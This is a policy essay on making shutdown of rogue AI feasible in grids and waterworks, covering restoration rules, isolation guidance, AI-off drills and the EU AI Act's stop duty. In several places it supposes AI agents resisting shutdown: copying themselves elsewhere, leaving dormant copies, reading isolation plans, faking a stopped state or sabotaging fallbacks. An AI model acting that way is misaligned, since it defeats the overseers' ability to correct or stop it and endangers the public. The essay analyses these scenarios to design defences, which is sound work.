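Black start rules have features that an AI fallback rule would need and that a general duty to "maintain resilience" lacks. Engineers can state the intended result, which is live lines, steady frequency and a given amount of demand restored. For a waterworks, the equivalent might be safe water at a minimum pressure in every district with the AI controller disconnected. The rules also name who must produce the restoration plan and who must approve it, so a regulator knows whom to question when a station turns out to be unavailable.

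Operators also pay for black-start capability in advance. A station owner earns little from equipment that may sit unused for decades, and without a contract or a legal duty would have reason to stop maintaining it. Plant owners would have the same reason not to keep staff who can run a plant without its AI. Público's *La CNMC fija el coste de reposición posapagón en 38,7 millones* (2026) reports that CNMC set the cost of restoring supply after the blackout at €38.7 million and passed it on to electricity bills. Consumer groups objected, although it comes to less than a euro per inhabitant. The figure excludes what operators pay to keep stations ready, so it is only part of the cost of a fallback.

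The Iberian experience also shows that a periodic test can be weak if it covers only the easiest part of a restoration. A utility could comply with an AI-off rule by switching off its forecasting tool for an hour on a mild Sunday, which would be like testing a hydro unit by starting it with nothing connected to it.

Other weaknesses come from what black-start planning takes for granted. It assumes that the emergency will be over in hours or a few days. Batteries at substations and telephone exchanges run down, and the panel's target for backup communications is 24 hours. If removing a hostile agent from the control systems took three weeks, operators would have to run a patchwork of islands for longer than the plans were meant to cover. (Proposals for prolonged operation in isolation try to deal with that case.)

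Restoration plans also assume that the control software will work normally once it has power. Dispatchers expect their screens to show the true breaker positions and their commands to arrive unaltered. Cortinas said nothing in the findings on the Iberian blackout pointed to a cyberattack, so it did not test that assumption. NERC has a standard on losing a control centre, EOP-008-2, and cybersecurity standards that deal with intrusion. But a backup control centre that runs the same compromised software gives dispatchers a second set of false readings. They would then need people at the substations to read the instruments and operate the breakers, and a way to talk to them that does not depend on that software.

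Black-start plans also depend on neighbouring countries and fuel suppliers. France and Morocco could help because their own grids were intact. If the same AI product had failed or turned hostile in several countries at once, each might have needed a first live line from the others. RTO Insider's *EOP-005* describes a report by FERC, NERC and the regional body Texas RE on the risk that natural gas disruptions pose to black-start plans. Gas supply relies on its own control systems, which may also contain AI.

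A black start aims to reconnect everyone, usually a district at a time. In an AI emergency, a dispatcher rebuilding the grid this way could restore power to a data centre that officials had cut off to stop a rogue agent. The plan needs a way to keep particular sites disconnected while their neighbours get power back, and the people doing the switching need to know which sites those are.

### A clause on restoration without learned software

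None of the American, European or British restoration rules appears to require operators to test their plans with machine-learning tools removed, and none of the panel's recommendations in Power Magazine's list would add such a requirement. The rules date largely from a time when there was little to remove. A clause to close the gap could read as follows:

1. At least every three years, and after any significant change to a learned component that its restoration plan relies on, each operator shall demonstrate that it can carry out the plan with all learned components disabled.
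2. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data. The term includes software that a supplier runs remotely or builds into a device, and excludes logic that people have written as explicit rules.
3. A component counts as disabled only if it can neither send commands, nor block them, nor alter the information that staff receive.
4. The demonstration shall include a black start with load, a period of stable island running and the joining of two islands. Staff from an ordinary shift shall carry it out together with the generators and distributors named in the plan, without using public telecommunications.
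5. The operator shall show that it can keep specified sites disconnected throughout the restoration.
6. The operator shall report the results to its regulator, including every step that failed, and shall repeat the failed steps within six months.

The definition in the second paragraph leaves ordinary relays and automatic reactors in place, so operators can keep the automation that the Iberian panel wanted more of. The third paragraph prevents a utility from merely telling staff to ignore an AI tool that still filters their alarms. It will also be the most expensive part for some owners, because a device with a built-in model may have no setting that turns the model off, and they would have to fit a bypass or buy a different device.

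Testing an ordinary shift prevents the utility from picking its most experienced staff, which matters if skills decline as automation spreads. The six-month and three-year figures are judgement calls. The panel's three-year interval suits generators, which change slowly, but a supplier may update an AI model every few weeks. The clause therefore ties extra tests to significant changes, and regulators would have to define "significant" so that it covers any new model version that affects the restart.

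No operator can black out a region to test the full sequence, so the demonstration would have to take place in parts, with a real generator and a real island in one area and simulators for the rest. A simulator can reproduce the frequency drop from a 10 MW block quite well, but it is much less useful for discovering unrecorded AI dependencies, since its builders include only the connections they know about. Disabling the components in the real control room, while the grid runs normally and a second team stands by, would reveal more of these dependencies. It would also put customers at some risk, and utilities could fairly ask who pays if the exercise causes a power cut.

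## Proposals to require that infrastructure can run without AI

A restoration test covers the hours after a grid has collapsed. Several proposals would also require the operators of grids, waterworks and other essential services to show that they can keep supplying customers for days or months without AI. An operator that had shown this could use AI as it liked in normal times. The main argument for this requirement is that officials will hesitate to shut down an AI system if a city's water depends on it.

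### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They had apparently stolen staff passwords, and they worked the breakers through remote-access tools and control software, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account by US investigators. To delay the repair, they erased computers, ruined the devices that connected substations to the control rooms, and scheduled the servers' backup power to disconnect. At one company they flooded the call centre with thousands of calls so customers could not report the outage.

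The companies restored power without their control software. SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, reports that field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual operation and closed the breakers by hand. Everyone had power again within three to six hours, although the control software was still infected. Two months later the companies were still operating under constraints.

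This attack is the best precedent for the view that people can run infrastructure without its automation. Attackers had taken over the control system, but power came back the same evening because the breakers could be operated by hand and the companies had staff who knew how to do it. The US investigators advised other owners to prepare plans for safe operation or shutdown that assume the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". That assumption would also cover a rogue AI agent inside a utility's software.

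The precedent is also small. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), rates the effect on the national power system as low. One of the three companies lost 30 substations. If a crew needed an hour for each, including travel, ten crews could restore all 30 in three hours, but they would need 30 hours for 300. SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way. As far as the published accounts show, neither side used machine learning.

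### CI Fortify and three months of isolation

In October 2025 Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published *CI Fortify*, guidance that encourages operators of critical infrastructure to develop two abilities. The first is to keep delivering critical services for three months with their vital operational technology (OT) disconnected from the internet and all other networks. The second is to rebuild those systems completely, in case an intruder got in before the disconnection or the disconnection is incomplete.

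To prepare, the operator first lists its equipment, then works out which systems each critical service needs and where staff could cut the connections. It keeps tested offline copies of firmware, settings and procedures for rebuilding, and stores spare parts where staff can reach them quickly. The agency expects isolation to disrupt business processes, so that people have to transfer by hand the information that software used to pass between networks. It concedes that operators may at first struggle to isolate their vital systems completely.

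CISA released a version modelled on the Australian one on 5 May 2026. It has the same two aims, isolation and recovery, but gives the period as "weeks to months". According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA advises operators to assume that in a conflict their telecommunications, internet and vendors will be unreliable and that an intruder will already have some access to the OT network. It also advises them to decide which customers cannot lose service, such as nearby military bases, and to set a minimum level of supply for them. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that energy utilities can favour one customer over another when capacity is short, but that water systems aren't designed to work that way. A waterworks running by hand may therefore have to supply nearly everyone.

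Crowell & Moring's *CISA's “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) explains that the recovery advice includes exercises in replacing compromised systems and switching to manual operation. Operators should also look for recovery procedures that depend on a licensing server or an office network, since these may be unreachable when staff need them. The law firm stresses that the guidance is not binding, but expects regulators, insurers and courts to find it hard to ignore after an incident. CISA has begun pilot assessments of individual operators, but the regional offices that will support them have lost many staff.

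More detailed instructions followed on 28 July 2026 from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and international partners, CISA among them according to WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*. They recommend isolating in stages, with the trigger for each stage set in advance. In their example, a fictional electricity transmission company takes five steps:

1. End access to OT for staff who work remotely.
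2. End remote access to OT from the company's own premises.
3. Cut all connections between OT and other networks.
4. Cut the less important connections to other OT networks.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The agencies also advise testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some of them may miss dependencies. Staff should keep a paper copy of the plan. Isolation has its own risks, because software misses security updates and people bring in data on removable media that may be infected. Complete physical isolation may also be impossible for an operator with many scattered sites that communicate over a carrier's network. For those links, the guidance recommends strong encryption and an emergency plan for losing them.

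### What would carry over to AI

The agencies wrote CI Fortify for state-sponsored cyberattacks in a crisis or war, and the Australian original does not mention AI. It would still achieve part of what an AI-off rule is meant to achieve. Cutting outside connections also cuts access to models on a vendor's servers, so an operator that actually ran in isolation for three months would have shown that it could do without remote AI. A regulator could justify the expense without a new theory of AI risk, which may matter if its utilities doubt that a rogue agent will ever appear.

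Isolating a network can leave AI running inside it. If the waterworks ran its chlorine controller on a server in its own building, the controller would count as a vital system, so it would keep running and stay connected to the pump throughout the isolation. In an AI-off exercise, staff therefore also need to disable the learned components within the isolated network.

Rebuilding needs a similar change. The offline copies may contain settings that an AI tool chose and nobody at the plant can explain. A waterworks would need a second set of settings for manual operation, such as a table of chlorine doses by flow rate and season. Staff would have to check these settings from time to time against the current water source and pumps.

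An intruder may also already be inside when an operator decides to isolate. Duncan Greatwood, who heads the security company Xage, argues in SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict* that isolation is not enough unless organisations also have control within the environment. His company sells security products, but the point is sound, and CISA itself assumes in its planning that intruders may already have access. The objection is stronger for a capable AI agent, which could prepare for the disconnection if it could read the isolation plan on the operator's network. This is another reason to keep the plan on paper.

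### How a fallback makes a shutdown credible

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework for responding to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, draws the clearest link between being able to run without AI and being willing to shut it down. It distinguishes the resilience that keeps such a system containable from resilience to the containment measures, which means that society can survive officials shutting down networks, data centres or power. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that the damage will be manageable.

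A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose officials think there is a probability *p* that an AI system is about to cause a loss *L*. A shutdown would prevent the loss with probability *q* and would itself cost *C*. On expected cost alone, the shutdown is worth ordering when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*q* × *L*)

If the threatened loss is $100 billion, the shutdown has a 50% chance of working and the disruption costs $20 billion, officials should wait until they are 40% sure the threat is real. If tested fallbacks cut the cost of disruption to $4 billion, officials need to be only 8% sure. Waiting for more evidence may give the agent time to copy itself elsewhere, which lowers *q*, the chance that the shutdown works. If *q* falls to 20%, officials without fallbacks would have to be completely certain of the threat for a shutdown just to break even, while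 officials with them could still act when 20% sure.

The figures are invented, and real officials would not have them, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. That effect is the strongest part of the case. Its drawback is that officials who act on weaker evidence will shut down more harmless systems. Each mistake would do less harm with a fallback, but the total harm could still rise.

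Gruetzemacher also argues that being able to run infrastructure without AI could deter a system that was weighing whether to resist human control, because the threat to shut it down would be more believable. This argument is more speculative, since it assumes that the system reasons this way and knows about the preparations. He notes that a system expecting to be replaced soon may take large risks anyway. The same system might also sabotage a good fallback before resisting.

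Part of his framework works without anyone giving an order. For accidental failures, such as trading or control agents that trigger each other faster than people can follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls. If a breaker fails, it should disconnect the systems. Because nobody has to decide in such a case, a fallback wouldn't make anyone more willing to act, but it would limit the damage when the breaker trips. For deliberate resistance by an AI system, he prefers measures that people authorise and escalate in steps, up to shutting down power and production. He acknowledges that the line between the two kinds of response needs more work and that the framework doesn't cover how to detect an incident.

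Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) focus on detection and escalation in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They find that the industry's safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that AI developers set escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making the reporting of AI incidents mandatory. Their main recommendations are for developers, researchers and governments, and none would require a utility to prove that it can run without AI. Both kinds of preparation are needed, because training staff to run a waterworks without AI helps little if nobody tells them that their AI supplier has lost control of a model. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if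 an AI system has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices.

### Switching to weaker models

Under an approach called safe fallback, regulators would require AI providers to build and test, in advance, a way to move their customers from a dangerous model to a weaker but more trusted one, or to software without AI. Proponents usually compare this to a hospital's backup generator. They argue that it must be compulsory because a provider keeps the profit from normal service but bears only part of the loss if a model causes a catastrophe, so it has too little reason to prepare for switching the model off.

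Suppose a utility uses an advanced model to watch its networks for intruders, and the provider receives credible reports that copies of the model are helping to attack other companies. The provider would send the utility's requests to an older model, with instructions rewritten for that model. The utility would call in human analysts to make up for the weaker monitoring. The provider would restore the advanced model after finding and fixing the cause. This could all happen within minutes if both had rehearsed it, and the utility would never be without monitoring.

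But using an older model still leaves AI in the control path. The older model may share weaknesses with its successor, including prompts that make both misbehave. It may also run in the same data centre, in which case cutting the power would shut down both. If the last trusted model were several generations old, customers might not tolerate the drop in ability.

Proponents can answer that the aim is to keep the disruption of a shutdown tolerable across the whole economy, and that most uses of AI don't involve controlling equipment such as breakers or pumps. That is a reasonable answer for a translation service or a company's customer support, but not for the dispatcher who has to disconnect a data centre or for chlorine dosing at a waterworks, where the fallback should be conventional automation or people. A sensible rule would set the type of fallback and the longest acceptable interruption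 for each function. The limit could be seconds for a machine in motion and days for a billing system.

Safe fallback helps while dangerous models run on servers that their providers control, but it cannot switch off a copy that has escaped to other computers. It would still limit the disruption if officials had to close whole data centres in response.

### Seventy-two hours without AI

The most concrete AI-specific proposal would require each operator to prove that it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with its present staff. Its proponents developed it for chemical plants, where separate safety systems already handle the emergency stop but it is uncertain whether people could run the plant afterwards. The table applies the proposal's elements to the waterworks.

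| Element | What the operator would have to settle | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Which signs of trouble end the AI's authority | The two chlorine analysers disagree, the dose swings up and down, or an operator distrusts the controller |
| Authority | Who may switch the AI off without asking | The operator on duty; the shift supervisor decides how long it stays off |
| Time to manual control | How soon staff must have the process stable | Chlorine within limits 30 minutes after the controller is off |
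| Remaining tools | What staff can still see and use | Analyser readings, fixed alarms, the pump's hand control, a printed dosing table |
| Return | What must happen before the AI regains control | Staff find the cause, then the controller only gives advice while they compare its doses with their own |

Two of these elements address weaknesses in ordinary override rules. Cybersecurity staff would investigate the AI but could not veto an urgent decision to switch it off, so the operator would not have to wait for a specialist. The staged return would guard against reconnecting the controller before anyone knows what went wrong, which a plant under pressure to restore output might otherwise do.

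The time limit gives inspectors a measurable test of whether staff can take over. The regulator would do better to base the limit on how long each process can safely go uncontrolled than to apply 30 minutes everywhere. A waterworks with six hours of treated water in its tanks could stop dosing and pumping from the works for half an hour without customers noticing, but a distillation column under pressure may allow much less time.

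The 72-hour figure is also a choice, with no study behind it, and CI Fortify's three months would be much harder to staff. If running the waterworks by hand takes two extra people at all times, 72 hours requires 144 hours of work, or twelve 12-hour shifts, which off-duty staff could cover. Over 90 days, the work comes to 4,320 hours. At 40 hours a week, that would require more than eight additional trained people, not counting cover for leave or illness. An operator could therefore pass a 72-hour test every year and still be unable to run the waterworks by hand for three months.

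Like black-start plans, a 72-hour test assumes a short emergency. Gruetzemacher points out that a contained AI system may leave dormant copies that start again when people reconnect the networks, so officials would have to keep the restrictions in place until they had removed the threat. Proponents of the 72-hour test can reply that a fixed figure gets testing started and will expose the worst dependencies, which is a good reason to begin with it. But passing the test would not prove readiness, so a regulator could also ask for a three-month staffing and supply plan alongside the live test.

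No evidence yet shows how well plants would perform without AI. The proposal's proponents illustrate it with an imagined exercise in which staff expect to stabilise a distillation column within half an hour but take much longer. Studies of skill loss in other automated work make that plausible, but only real drills would show how often it happens.

No one appears to have published a cost-benefit study of AI-off drills either. On the invented figures above, a fallback that saves $16 billion in a once-a-century shutdown is worth $160 million a year on average. If preparing every affected operator in the country cost more than that a year, the saving alone would not justify the expense, and proponents would have to argue that an earlier shutdown might prevent catastrophes. Preventing them is the largest possible benefit and the hardest to estimate.

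Supporters' better answer is that much of the preparation would be useful even without an AI emergency. The Australian Signals Directorate argues that teams and systems ready for isolation will also cope better with severe weather and safety incidents, and that tested plans shorten recovery from ordinary cyberattacks. A waterworks whose staff can dose chlorine by hand would benefit in the same way, because controllers also fail for ordinary reasons such as a bad update. This argument supports spending on the inventory, the backups and basic manual skills, which are useful in many kinds of failure. It is weaker for measures needed only in an AI emergency, such as a bypass around a model built into a device that otherwise works well.

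## The EU AI Act: AI allowed in safety functions if a person can stop it

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI in safety functions without banning it. No provision keeps a neural network out of a waterworks' automatic chlorine shutoff or a substation's protection system. An AI system that performs such a function can count as high-risk. If it does, the provider, usually the company that developed it, must meet certain requirements before selling it, including a way for a person to stop it. The deployer, here the utility, has duties while using the system.

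A good argument for this approach is that a ban would also exclude AI that prevents accidents, such as a model that detects a clogged sampling pipe that the fixed trip misses. Lawmakers writing one law for hospitals, employers and power grids cannot judge which models are good enough for which function, so the Act requires the provider to judge this and keep the evidence. The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, document the design, build in logging, and make the system accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

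According to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the Act adds to energy law, technical safety requirements and the EU's directives on cybersecurity and resilience, and replaces none of them. A neural network that the Act permits in an emergency shutdown function could therefore still fail an assessment under IEC 61511.

### How an AI system becomes high-risk

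The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that not all automated decision-making software meets this definition. Conventional automation such as a fixed-limit relay does not, so ordinary protection equipment falls outside the Act. But the definition covers more than machine learning. A list of AI types in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, includes expert systems, which reason from knowledge that people have encoded and need no training data.

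Under Article 3(14), as amended by the Omnibus in July 2026, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second criterion covers systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety. An AI controller that a vendor sells to save chlorine could qualify, because a bad dose can make people ill. The Omnibus reinforced this distinction in Article 6, under which systems that serve solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or performance optimisation are not safety components (6(1a)) unless their failure would endanger health and safety (6(1b)).

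Annex III lists the uses that Article 6(2) makes high-risk. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Recital 55, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Components used only for cybersecurity do not count. A fire alarm fits this description because a building works without one, but the chlorine controller fits it badly because the waterworks relies on it to treat its water. On a literal reading, the AI with the most influence over the water could escape the high-risk rules because the plant depends on it. Article 6(1b) supports the opposite conclusion and should prevail, since a recital only helps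 people interpret the articles.

The Commission's draft also limits point 2 to systems whose deployer a member state has designated a "critical entity" under a separate directive on resilience, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The same chlorine alarm could therefore be high-risk in a large city but not in a small town. A utility need not tell vendors whether it has been designated, but it can demand high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents. In May 2026 the compliance-software vendor Modulos reported in *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026) that many utilities had not yet been designated.

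Article 6(3) lets providers exempt some systems that Annex III would otherwise cover. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than any of these. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation is not merely preparatory, so a tool that told a dispatcher which breakers to open would not qualify on that ground. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system, but one that concludes its product is not a safety component has to do neither, so there may be no public record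 of its decision.

Classification depends on the use the provider intends, as described in its manuals, contracts and advertising. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider that markets a general-purpose model for almost any task is treated as intending high-risk uses unless it clearly and consistently excludes them. A utility that connected a general-purpose agent to its alarms and used it to decide on emergency shutdowns would change the agent's intended purpose. Article 25 would then give the utility all of a provider's duties, including responsibility for the stop function.

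AI built into equipment can also be classed as high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a safety component of a product that EU law requires a third party to assess, such as some pressure equipment. The Omnibus removed machinery from the products this rule covers directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

### What the stop button stops

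Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 14(4)(e), they must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves the provider some room to decide what kind of stop suits the system. *CHAPTER III*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman, reproduces Article 14 and the deployer's duties in Article 26, and the Omnibus amended neither article.

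Only the AI system has to halt. Water keeps flowing and customers keep drawing electricity, so whether the halt is safe depends on what happens to these processes afterwards.

Suppose the waterworks treats 500 cubic metres an hour and the AI controller is set to add one gram of chlorine per cubic metre, so the pump adds 500 grams an hour. If someone stops the AI and the pump holds that rate, the dose falls to half a gram per cubic metre when the morning flow reaches 1,000 cubic metres an hour, and rises to two grams when the night flow drops to 250. If the pump stops as well, untreated water enters the network. To stop the AI safely, the waterworks needs another way to control the dose. A conventional controller could multiply the measured flow by a fixed dose, with the separate high-chlorine trip still working, or staff could adjust the pump by hand from a printed table.

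Stopping an AI system on a grid can be harder, because electricity supply and demand have to match from second to second. If an AI system controls batteries that are supplying 300 MW, and the batteries stop when it does, the grid loses 300 MW at once. If the batteries keep following its last instruction and have 600 MWh left, they run out after two hours. Before anyone presses the stop button, the dispatcher needs 300 MW available elsewhere and generators whose ordinary governors can correct the frequency. The batteries also need a fixed schedule for ramping down. The AI system's provider can supply the button and perhaps the schedule, but not the spare generation.

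Stopping an AI that performs a protective function can remove the protection. If a data centre's AI fire-alarm controller stops, the data centre has no fire detection unless conventional detectors take over. If an AI trip at the waterworks stops, either the chlorine pump has to stop too or a fixed trip has to be ready. The stop requirement therefore favours designs that keep a conventional layer underneath, although Article 14 does not mention one. Article 15 lists backup or fail-safe plans only as measures a provider may use to make its system robust.

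Article 14 also does not require the stop function to be independent of the AI. A provider could offer an on-screen button that sends a shutdown request to the software it is meant to stop. That may be enough for a model that gives bad forecasts, but it gives much less assurance against a rogue agent, which might ignore the request or show the system as stopped while it continued to run. Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses, which is a different problem from an AI system that resists its own overseers. A hardwired switch that cuts the AI's connection to the pump would give stronger protection, and a future technical standard could require one.

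Once the utility puts the system to use, Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. Authority matters at a waterworks where the night operator fears having to justify a shutdown to management, though it doesn't ensure that the operator can notice a problem and act in time. If the utility has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

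This last duty comes closest to requiring that a plant can run without its AI. A waterworks that cannot dose chlorine without the controller would endanger its customers by suspending it, so it needs an alternative to be able to comply. But the Act does not require the waterworks to test that alternative, nor does it specify how quickly staff must take over or how long they must be able to run the plant without the AI. A utility could satisfy an inspector with a trained overseer and a working stop button even if nobody could run the plant once the button was pressed.

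### What counts as a safety function on a grid

The Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026. National authorities will probably start from them, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have adopted one yet. The table gives some examples from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

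| Use of AI | High-risk? | Commission's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown procedures | Yes | It concerns critical functions |
| Warning a grid control room of likely outages | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator acts on it |
| Forecasting electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
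| Forecasting grid imbalances | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems "remain independently operational" |
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It has a direct safety function |
| Monitoring grid networks for cyberattacks | No | It serves only cybersecurity and is separate from grid controls |

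The first row is the most relevant to an emergency shutdown. The Commission treats supporting a person's decision on whether to open a breaker as a safety function, even though the system does not open the breaker itself. A tool that examined grid data and advised a dispatcher on whether to disconnect a data centre would probably be high-risk, while a load forecast probably would not be, although the dispatcher might rely on it just as much.

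Several examples are hard to reconcile. For example, the Commission excludes a system that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, because it merely enriches the operator's decision. The included system also supports a decision, so the difference presumably lies in the reference to critical functions. But an operator checking an anomaly may not know whether it will lead to a shutdown.

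The Commission also uses the fact that infrastructure can operate without an AI system to support opposite results. It includes AI that detects heavy vehicles on weak bridges, noting that people can manage the bridges without it and that it is therefore an additional protection, like an emergency button. It excludes an AI traffic-analysis tool partly because traffic systems can function without it. Recital 55 may explain the bridge example, but if so, the ability to function without the AI cannot by itself justify excluding the traffic tool. The better explanation is that only the bridge detector guards against a particular physical danger.

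According to Addleshaw Goddard, the draft's general principle is that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Yet the Commission excludes the outage warning partly because it only informs an operator, who then decides. A vendor could reasonably infer that adding an operator can take a system out of the category. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft treats connected AI systems, including agents that coordinate their actions, as one system when their combined purpose or output materially influences a decision. A vendor therefore could not avoid the rules by selling a shutdown adviser as a harmless detector plus a harmless recommender.

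The exclusions can be read as rewarding companies for keeping AI separate from their safety systems. A gas company's maintenance model avoids the high-risk requirements if the company keeps conventional safety systems that work whatever the AI predicts, but not if the model takes over part of the protection. IEC 61511 creates much the same incentive for ordinary control systems. The incentive is sensible, because a missed maintenance need is much less dangerous when a pressure switch will still close the valve.

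Critics can object that the draft leaves out advisory AI that operators depend on. The European Commission argues that a false outage warning does not cause an outage, but it does not discuss missed warnings, which are more serious if staff have come to assume that no warning means no problem. It accepts that a malfunction in the imbalance forecast can affect grid stability and lead to a supply failure, but finds no direct link to harm. That exclusion looks hard to defend under Article 6(1b), where the test is whether a failure would endanger health and safety and the word "direct" does not appear. Lawmakers adopted that paragraph after the draft was published, so the final guidelines may need to justify the exclusion better. Bayern Innovativ, writing after the adoption, counts AI that ensures load distribution and grid stability as a safety component.

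Rewarding separation works well in the pipeline example, where independent equipment performs the safety function. It works less well for control-room warnings and forecasts, where a person performs that function and the AI influences what that person knows. An AI tool may also be optional when the utility buys it but indispensable five years later, after the staff who worked without it have retired. Because its intended purpose hasn't changed, the classification rules don't clearly require anyone to reassess it. The Commission could address this by excluding advisory systems only where the utility has shown that its staff and safety systems can perform the safety function with the AI switched off. Providers classify their own systems and may know little about a customer's plant, which also makes enforcement harder.

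The Commission is aware of the gap. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it noted proposals to extend the infrastructure category to systems integral to reliability and continuity in a review on 22 May 2026. It considered any amendment premature and put the proposals on a list of issues to monitor. Such an extension would probably cover imbalance forecasts, and perhaps the AI that manages a data centre's backup generators. Under the present draft, that generator software could count only as service optimisation, although it may determine whether cutting the grid supply stops the computing.

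### Dates, fines and the missing standard

The high-risk duties for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

Older systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. The duties do not apply to a system already on the market before the starting date unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model. If a vendor sells one AI protection device in November 2027, a utility could buy an identical one in 2032 that has never had to meet the stop requirement. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not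 changed. Whether regularly updated software stays exempt depends largely on which changes authorities regard as significant.

Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers or deployers that breach their high-risk duties (text with the latest changes in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For an energy group with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Smaller companies face the lower of the two limits, so a software firm with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a publicly owned waterworks might face no fine.

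Providers also lack an agreed way to show that their stop function is good enough. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one standard has appeared, on quality management. The standard on human oversight is still in development. For infrastructure AI under Annex III, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

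Until that standard exists, each provider has to work out what "a safe state" means for its own product. For the chlorine controller, a useful standard would specify what takes over when the AI stops, how quickly it must take over, and whether the stop has to work even when the AI software is not responding.

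## Bills that would require override or shutdown of AI by law

Legislators outside the EU have proposed going further than its stop-button duty. A Montana bill would have required infrastructure owners to be able to take control back from AI and keep operating without it, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill became law. A bill in the US Congress would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, including on government orders, and an amendment to a UK bill would let a minister close data centres. Neither of these two proposals has become law.

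### Montana's override duty and its removal

SB 212 was a deregulatory bill with a shutdown duty inside it. Its sponsor, State Senator Daniel Zolnikov, wanted to establish a right to own and use computing resources, which government could restrict only for a compelling reason and no more than necessary. But the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), in the version he introduced, also imposed three duties on organisations that let an AI system control a critical infrastructure facility, even in part:

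1. They had to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time".
2. In a full shutdown, they had to consider the disruption it might cause to infrastructure.
3. They had to adopt, test and annually review a policy with a fallback, so that they could keep the facility running and under control without the AI.

The first duty concerns override and the third concerns recovery. A waterworks could not have complied just by installing a stop button that its staff were afraid to use. The bill did not bar AI from any function, and it defined AI as machine-learning systems, so it did not cover relays and fixed trips. It came closer than any other bill discussed here to what proponents of AI-off drills want.

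The text was also vague. It set no minimum period for running without AI, named no inspector and provided no penalty. A utility might have argued that a week was a reasonable time to regain control.

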